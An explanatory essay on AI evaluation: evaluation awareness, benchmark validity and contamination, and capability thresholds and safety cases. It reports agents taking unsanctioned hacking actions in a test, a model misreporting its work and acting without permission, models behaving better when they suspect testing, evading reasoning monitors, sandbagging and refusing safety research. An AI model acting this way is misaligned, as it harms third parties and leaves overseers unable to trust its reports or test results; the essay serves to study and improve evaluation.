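A test that went wrong in July 2026 shows how hard this makes the results to interpret. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation of hacking skills. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. CyberScoop reports that two models took 19 malicious actions across 10 of 122 runs. AISI says no harm resulted.

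That is about 8% of runs, a rate that should not be expected in everyday use. Discussing separate incidents, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to behave this way without instructions to carry out a cyberattack. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the Institute's researchers were also unsure how far the agents believed the scenario was fictional. An agent might attack a target more readily if it thinks the target is imaginary.

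"Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (UK AISI, October 2026) replayed the scenario with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so a mistaken belief that the target was fictional probably doesn't explain all of the behaviour, although the model may not have believed what it was told. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. This resembles the gap between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, since knowing that an action is wrong did not reliably stop the model from taking it.

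Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a fifth of runs, testers will measure an attack rate of 8%. If its successor has the same tendencies but suspects a test in four-fifths of runs, they will measure 2%, even though the successor is no safer in real use.

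The newer models may well have improved. Researchers could check this by comparing the attack rate in runs where the models mention a test with the rate in runs where they don't, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Researchers can detect such suspicions by reading a model's reasoning or examining its internal activity, but either method may miss some.

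The problem may be growing. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz concludes that similar alignment scores for the two models mean OpenAI is losing ground. The evidence doesn't go that far, because nobody has shown how much the extra awareness changed the scores. Still, similar scores are clearly less reassuring for the newer model.

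Testers can partly avoid the problem by varying where a test starts. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models coding work inside an imitation AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to do such research, and a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it. Later tests by UK AISI also found no unprompted sabotage, and this is stronger evidence because the models tested, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused. UK AISI then added a test that starts with sabotage already under way and checks whether the model continues it. Some of those results were worrying, and UK AISI called for close attention to them.

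### The model OpenAI did not release

Safety tests can still detect a decline, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but dropped it in late September. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model wrote better than earlier OpenAI models and was more capable of finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe.

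Part of the decline may have been a side effect of making the model more useful. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less "lazy", and described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and persisting when it gets difficult. Persistence can help an agent finish a job, but it can also lead the agent to do something nobody authorised, so a single score that rewarded finished work could have risen while the behaviour that worried OpenAI got worse.

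The dishonesty is harder to explain as a trade-off, since users gain nothing from a false account of what an agent did. It can also inflate measurements of capability, because people may count a failed task as a success if the agent says it has checked its work when it hasn't.

A bad result like this one is more informative than a good one. If models behave better when they recognize a test, a good result could reflect either real alignment or that recognition, while GPT-6.1 Astra's failures are all the more reason to take the problem seriously. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November after it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a milder form of the dishonesty that had helped to stop GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that the model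 had become easier to jailbreak, so the company changed when the model refuses high-risk requests. Mowshowitz says this fixed only part of the problem.

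## What standards must a claim of progress meet?

OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests is a claim about progress, and so is every new record in mathematics or coding. How far readers should believe such a claim depends on what the test measures, who ran it and what they had agreed to count as success. Seven standards cover most of the ways these claims can go wrong, and well-known tests have fallen short of nearly all of them.

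### Construct validity

A test of reasoning should measure reasoning, not memory or skill at following instructions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark designers argue that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. The team narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts reviewed those.

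| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers also judged 47.8% of the definitions contested, often because the concept being defined, such as "harmlessness", has many possible meanings.

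Full marks on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, would support a claim about AIME problems but not about mathematics in general. Contestants may not use calculators, so the organisers pick numbers that are easy to work with. A model could get every answer right and still go wrong on the same problems with larger numbers.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also stops at 2024, so it leaves out most of the tests that companies now quote.

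Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks were valid. Two tests of the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different things should agree less. The capability tests did not distinguish well between abilities, since reasoning tests often agreed with knowledge tests as closely as with one another. Among the safety tests, those meant to measure the same property often ranked models quite differently.

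The capability result is partly due to testing tiny models alongside very large ones, which exaggerates correlations, as it did for Ren and colleagues. Disagreement between safety tests is also ambiguous, because two designers may have defined bias differently, each for good reasons.

The clearest finding was that accuracy on BBQ, the social bias test that Ren and colleagues had criticised, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

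### Contamination and faulty scoring

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three engineers reviewed each candidate problem, and it became the usual coding benchmark cited in model launches. The company stopped using it in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

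One reason was faulty scoring. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests covered work beyond the description, as in one problem that described a single bug but was tested on three.

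The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that 59.4% of the whole benchmark was faulty, but OpenAI audited only the problems that o3 had trouble solving. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, and the rest were sound, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%.

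The other reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the questions or answers in training. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one problem, which depended on an unmentioned setting, GPT-5.2 identified roughly which later version of the software had introduced that setting.

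Faulty problems can help detect contamination, since a model that passes an unfair test has probably seen the answer. Those 31 problems accounted for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record score had risen in the previous six months.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but in July 2026 its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and some models had copied fixes from the projects' own records of past changes. Broken tasks could account for at most 30 of those 57 points. But copying could have inflated scores on the sound tasks too, so nobody can say how much of the rise was real.

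Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. This would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on whatever cleaner subset exists. The second score is probably the most useful item. For SWE-bench Verified, it would cover the roughly 418 problems with no known fault, so readers could see whether a new record depended on the remaining problems.

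Even a clean test stops being useful at saturation, when the leading systems all score close to the maximum. Careful design can postpone this. Epoch AI points out that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, remained useful for about two years, even though reasoning models arrived in that time. Its makers had paid experts to review each question and to try questions from outside their own fields.

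### Fair comparisons with people

A claim that a model beats people means little unless it specifies which people. Suppose a software repair takes a regular maintainer one hour and a contractor ten, a gap within the range METR found. An agent that needs three hours is more than three times as fast as the contractor but takes three times as long as the maintainer, and a company could truthfully report either comparison in a press release.

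*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers who compare a model with people to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for any important differences in test conditions. If the model can search the web and the people cannot, its lead partly reflects web access. The standard asks developers who make no human comparison to explain why.

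### Stated uncertainty

Companies have competed for leads of a point or two on SWE-bench Verified. With 500 problems and scores around 80%, two equally good models could easily score up to five points apart by chance, so a smaller lead in total score isn't enough to show that one model is better.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two causes of such gaps. A model can answer the same question differently each time (prediction noise), and the test's designers could have written other questions (data noise). Repeating a test reduces only prediction noise. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a set of 40 physics problems that each model attempts five times. That gives 200 attempts, but a model that happens to suit those 40 problems will look too good however often it repeats them.

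Wang recommends comparing models question by question, which removes much of the noise. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 70. If we looked only at the totals, we would expect a gap at least this large between equally good models about 10% of the time. But suppose the models disagree on only 14 questions, and A is right on 12 of those. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time. The question-by-question comparison therefore gives much stronger evidence that A is better.

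### Disclosed elicitation and cost

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. It can change a score as much as a new model can, as the different harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 showed. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness for that test in February 2026. Without the warning, someone comparing scores from before and after the upgrade might credit the newer models with improvements that came from the harness.

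Developers have often left such details out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and identified example questions and elicitation conditions as weak points across the industry. Artificial Analysis does better on its methods page, where a table gives the scoring method for each test in its index and shows whether models may use tools and whether the questions are private.

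The same disclosure should include cost. If a gain comes mainly from spending more on each task, as Fable 5.2's gain on AutomationBench seems to have, a customer with a fixed budget might get none of it.

### Independence from the developer

When OpenAI announced o3 in late 2024, the model scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

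Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's role, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about that role. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online discussion in which a contractor raised the matter, Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

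None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company can benefit from having the answers even if it never trains on them, because it can try many versions of a model and announce the one that scores best. The 50 held-back solutions guard against this, but imprecisely, because a model that solves 25% of such problems on average would typically score between 13% and 37% on a set that small.

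Critics of a benchmark can have interests too. The Decoder noted that a leaked test can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, so OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire SWE-bench Verified. In its favour, OpenAI published examples of the faults, which outsiders can check, and later criticised the replacement it had recommended. Outside evaluators also lose some independence when the developer decides what they may publish, as with the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

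### A criterion fixed in advance

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which consolidates published advice on AI evaluation, recommends registering the test protocol before running the test. Otherwise the people making a claim can wait until they see the results to choose which tasks count and what score is good enough.

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows what can happen without a settled criterion. Some of Microsoft's rights were to last until OpenAI achieved AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* traces how the terms changed. According to public reporting, the original 2019 arrangement let OpenAI make the initial decision about whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any such declaration. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological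 milestones. They have not said why, but they had rewritten the AGI terms twice within seven years.

The same paper, published in June 2026 by J. E. Aguilera Briones, offers a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived. It grades a definition of AGI on five criteria:

- **Testability:** competent people could agree on whether a system has met the definition.
- **Generality:** the definition requires breadth across areas that nobody can change after seeing the results.
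- **Autonomy:** it states whether a system must set its own goals.
- **Comparison:** it specifies the people or other standard that the system has to match.
- **Stability:** the rule keeps the same meaning over time.

A separate, ungraded audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can challenge it and who can change it. Aguilera Briones keeps the audit separate because a definition can be sound even if its author profits from it.

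The paper groups definitions by their unit of achievement, meaning the thing they count.

| What the definition counts | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing paid work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale of depth and breadth | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
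| Matching people's full ability profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that no single definition is possible or desirable, gets a low grade for testability and no others.

One argument for calling current AI AGI is that it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. This argument can succeed if AGI is measured by performance at tasks. It fails under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which also uses a well-educated adult as the benchmark but requires AI to match that adult in every domain, including long-term memory. People using these two measures could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AI is AGI. More evidence about capability cannot settle which measure to use, because that choice depends on what the definition is for.

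Evidence can still make the choice of definition matter less. The paper also cited ARC-AGI-2 against the claim, because the best competition entry of 2025 scored only 24% on it. The best models now get nearly full marks, so that objection is much weaker, but the one about memory remains. If a future system met all five kinds of definition, there would be little left to argue about. The grades are provisional, since one person chose the definitions and assigned the grades, and nobody has checked whether other graders would agree.

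### Forty-nine physics problems out of fifty

The physics benchmark *TheoPhysEval*, from October 2026, is a good example for applying these standards. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for research calculations with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Contributors often changed the setting of a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem adapts a published result about black holes from five dimensions to four. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to solve it, and two of the weaker models simply reused the five-dimensional formulas.

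With web search and other tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. If these are a random sample of similar problems, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 90% to 99.6%. A project that needed ten such calculations in a row to be correct would succeed 35% of the time at the bottom of that range and 96% at the top.

The problems were not a random sample, because the organisers mostly invited people they knew. Some problems were also linked, and each agent attempted the set only once. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without it, but this does not show that web search makes it worse at physics. The difference arose largely because an early sign error spread through the linked problems.

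Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46, is also uncertain. Astra solved every problem that Opus did, plus three more. If two equally good models disagreed on three problems, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time. The difference in cost is clearer. Without web search they both solved 46, but the whole set cost $95 with Astra and $275 with Opus.

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the contributors rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. These cases are also evidence against contamination. Some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, so their answers could have leaked, but Astra cannot have copied these correct answers from a key that was wrong.

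Disagreement with Astra prompted the corrections, so if Astra and a contributor made the same mistake, it would probably have gone unnoticed. After the final runs, the researchers also found that two problems had left some conventions open, and they accepted the agents' choices. Both decisions were reasonable, but the result would have been more secure if the researchers had set a rule in advance and rechecked a random sample of the answers that matched the key.

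No physicists took the test under the same conditions, so there is no measured human baseline for Chandra and colleagues' suggestion that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. The errors in the answer key give that suggestion some informal support. One of the two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, which raises a question about independence, but Google's own entry, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came third with 34, so any loyalty to an employer is unlikely to have helped Astra.

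The result is strong evidence that Astra can carry out well-defined calculations with known methods across much of theoretical physics. It does not show that Astra can decide which calculations are worth doing. Physicists also have to find a good question, turn it into a calculation, and switch to a related question when the first proves too hard. In the researchers' experience, current agents do not adapt well in this way, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that people find uninteresting. The researchers offer this as an impression and have not measured it.

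### What question does the test answer?

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) starts with questions people have about AI and considers which tests would help answer them. The questions include whether AI can do a person's whole job, carry out AI research, learn on the fly, or come up with new ideas.

Even a high score on TheoPhysEval is little evidence that an AI can produce new ideas, because the problems need only known techniques. The collection FrontierMath: Open Problems is a better test of this, because Epoch AI selects unsolved problems with a reasonable chance of requiring what mathematicians would recognise as a new idea. Any solution is therefore worth examining for one. In August 2026, the article's author had the impression that AI's mathematical insights were still of a kind people regularly have. That impression may need revising, because the Navier–Stokes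 result came a few weeks later.

The useful measure of learning on the fly is how much a system's score changes, rather than how high it is. In EBR-bench, an AI system plays the same long strategy board game repeatedly. By August, systems played fairly well from the start but improved little, if at all, with practice, so a high first score would have been misleading as evidence of learning. Whether systems learn on the fly also matters for safety, because a test before release cannot establish an upper limit on the abilities of a system that keeps improving in use.

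The best test for a question may fail several of the usual standards. For example, an AI agent runs Andon Café, a real café. A single café gives no confidence interval, and nobody could repeat the experiment under the same conditions. MirrorCode, which tests whether AI can recreate software, is far easier to repeat and score. But its tasks are highly structured, unlike running a business, so someone who wants to know whether AI can manage a small shop would learn more from the café.

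## How do staged evaluation templates work?

A staged evaluation template is a fixed form that sets out ordered levels or steps and the evidence required at each. A company about to release a model is better off if it has settled beforehand which evidence will count, as a template does, while someone curious about whether AI can run a shop can take their time weighing Andon Café against MirrorCode. The phrase is not an established term. Here it covers four kinds of scheme: ladders of capability, capability thresholds, safety cases and reporting templates.

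Staged evaluation templates have five parts in common, and a driving test has all of them. It has a claim (this person can drive safely alone), an order of steps (theory before the road), required evidence (an exam score and the examiner's notes), someone who judges that evidence, and a consequence (the licence).

| Scheme | Claim | Levels or steps | Evidence | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
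| Ladder of capability | How able and how general a system is | Ordered levels | Comparison with people on many tasks | Anyone | Nothing automatic |
| Capability threshold | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | One or more danger levels | Tests of that ability and expert opinion | Mostly the developer | More safeguards, or delay |
| Safety case | A system is safe enough in a given use | A main claim divided into smaller ones | Test results tied to each small claim | The developer, an auditor or a regulator | Permission to go ahead, or not |
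| Reporting template | The developer tested the model as described | Items to fill in | Methods, conditions and scores | Readers and regulators | Publication, and fines if a law requires the report |

### Levels of AGI

The best-known staged template is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which is modeled on the standard levels of driving automation. "Levels of AGI" compares nine earlier definitions of AGI and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so consciousness is irrelevant. It should require both breadth and depth. It should cover mental tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones. It should count what a system could do, even if no one has deployed it. Its tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are hard to grade. It should mark stages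 along the way instead of a single endpoint.

The ladder rates depth ("performance" in the paper) separately from breadth ("generality"). A chess program can therefore rate high on performance and very low on generality.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through a website |
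| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

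From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question. A chess program that beats 95% of all adults, most of whom hardly play, might beat only 60% of club players, which would make it Competent rather than Expert.

The general column is much harder to apply. A system reaches a level if it performs that well on "most" mental tasks. Morris and colleagues later suggest that this will mean a very high share, though probably below 100%, and leave the exact figure to future research. They also leave open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be required. They didn't propose a benchmark, so every placement in their table is approximate. Google DeepMind's later three-stage protocol compares systems with adults in general, so its percentiles would need adjustment to fit these levels.

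Two of the principles also conflict. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, then adds that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write prompts that got its best results. Judging the system by its potential supports the higher rating, but a test that resembles ordinary use would produce the lower one.

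Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully independent agent. Higher capability makes more autonomy possible, but not necessarily wise. For example, a hospital could use a system with Expert-level capability only to check spelling.

### From early warning to safeguard at OpenAI

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards. These thresholds are the core of the safety frameworks that the large AI companies publish. Google DeepMind, for example, calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the September 2025 version of its framework pairs them with early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches them.

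OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

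In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automatically find and exploit software flaws that matter in practice. To count as Critical, it must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

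The process starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score that suggests a model may have reached a capability level. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best harness available. They treat the result as a lower limit on what the model can do, since attackers may find better methods later. The scores go into a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews. The committee can decide that the model has reached the level or that it hasn't, or it can ask for a deeper study, such as an expert attempt to misuse the model.

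If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The committee then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

Astra, the model that became GPT-6 Astra, went through these steps in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, given test results and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access and better encryption of the model's weights,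 the numbers that make up the trained network.

After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, the first model the company had placed there. OpenAI released Astra two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful hacking.

The steps came in the right order, but the template did not yet specify safeguards for a Critical model when OpenAI needed them. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The post of 1 September, which set out the safeguards Astra required, still linked to the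 old framework. OpenAI had defined the danger level long before Astra existed, but it decided on the safeguards after it already had the model. The framework can be read either way on whether the requirement to halt applied in August, when the finding was still preliminary.

OpenAI was still using the two levels in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests for both levels in biology, only Critical-level tests in cybersecurity, and only High-level tests in self-improvement. This suggests that OpenAI now assumes High-level hacking ability and doesn't yet think Critical-level self-improvement is close.

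### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in 2023 as a stricter kind of template. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version tied each level of capability to required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive's reason, reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, was that such promises made little sense for one company while its competitors rushed ahead.

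The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, help with new kinds, misaligned AI in positions where it could do lasting damage, and automated research. It replaces the fixed lists of controls for future models with a recommendation that, at each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, and it suggests some of what that argument will probably need. Anthropic keeps these recommendations for the whole industry separate from its own plans, and says it can't commit to following all of them alone.

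A model crosses the automated research threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means making two normal years of progress in one. If a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, the combined effect equals a ninefold increase in computing power. At double speed, it would achieve the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year.

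Anthropic revised this definition twice within months. In April it clarified that the doubling refers to progress in AI, not to researchers' productivity. In July it excluded a case raised in discussion, where progress stays level only because AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to make measurable. Even before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had found it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that its earlier research threshold had been reached, and said the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

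On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a report dated one day earlier, the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Both statements can be true, because the threshold counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, and the filing relies on what Anthropic expects from future models. The evidence therefore includes forecasts, which give earlier warning than test scores but are harder for outsiders to check.

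The consequences are less clear than at OpenAI. Anthropic's policy requires outsiders to review its Risk Report, a regular public account of its models' dangers, if the report omits important information and covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if it crosses the automated research threshold. On a literal reading, the November decision need not trigger a review, because the decision concerns the company's pace and no particular model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive and a designated officer judge whether a Risk Report is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the danger anyway.

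Some of the safeguards planned for this threshold were ready before Anthropic reached it. In February, the company set a goal of developing an in-house method of finding jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal had a clear claim, a date and a stated form of evidence, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

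### An inability argument, step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on such arguments for decades. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. This is an inability argument, and it runs from a broad claim down to test results:

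1. The main claim is that using the model as planned poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer identifies the routes by which the model could cause serious harm. One might be an unskilled criminal who uses it to break into a hospital's network.
3. For each route, the developer picks proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack. A model that could help with the attack should be able to do them.
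4. The developer specifies the test conditions, including the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget.
5. The model fails the proxy tasks under those conditions.

If every step holds, the failures in step 5 support the claim in step 1. The argument breaks if the developer has overlooked a route, if a proxy task is harder than the attack it stands for, or if better prompting would have let the model succeed. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If that is possible, OpenAI's framework suggests assuming a cautiously high estimate of the model's true ability.

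Results from the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network show how evidence can support or defeat an inability argument. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, which would support a claim that this model can't attack well-defended companies. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, as the Institute reported in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (December 2026). No defenders were active, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start, so the result does not prove that they could break into a real company's network. It still defeats an inability argument, because the burden of proof is on the developer to show that the model can't do it.

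A developer in that position needs another kind of argument, and OpenAI lists several. Against malicious users, the developer might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that only trusted people have access. Against a misaligned model, the developer might argue that the model has good values, that it follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would notice and stop any harm, or that it lacks the permissions to cause harm. These claims are all harder to establish than inability because they concern how people and models will behave, not just what a model can do. Anthropic similarly expects, in its policy, that its case against sabotage by its models will rely on their limited abilities at first and will need further support once the risk becomes harder to rule out.

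Newer proposals call for safety cases before there is a finished model to test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal, and admits that making one as rigorous for AI as for aircraft will be hard because new abilities can emerge with each generation of models.

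OpenAI also plans to let outside auditors check whether the data support its safety claims and whether it kept to its stated conditions, according to a Russian report, *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). The auditors would also look for training methods that reward deception or sabotage. OpenAI and the auditors would agree on the scope and record the claims beforehand. In late September, the company was still discussing trials with possible auditors.

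### Reporting templates and the law

A reporting template is the least ambitious of the four, because it records what a developer did without setting a level that the model has to reach. STREAM, the 2025 standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, comes with a three-page form. The form covers the comparisons with people described earlier, how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's best performance, and what they concluded.

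Anthropic's Risk Reports follow a broader template. In each one, Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, the evidence about every model covered, and the safeguards and how well they work. It must then estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months and disclose where it has removed material.

Governments have made some of this compulsory. GovAI describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) compares the two state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require much the same of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue,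 but they will have only 72 hours to report an incident. California's law also requires a public report with each new frontier model. In that report, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

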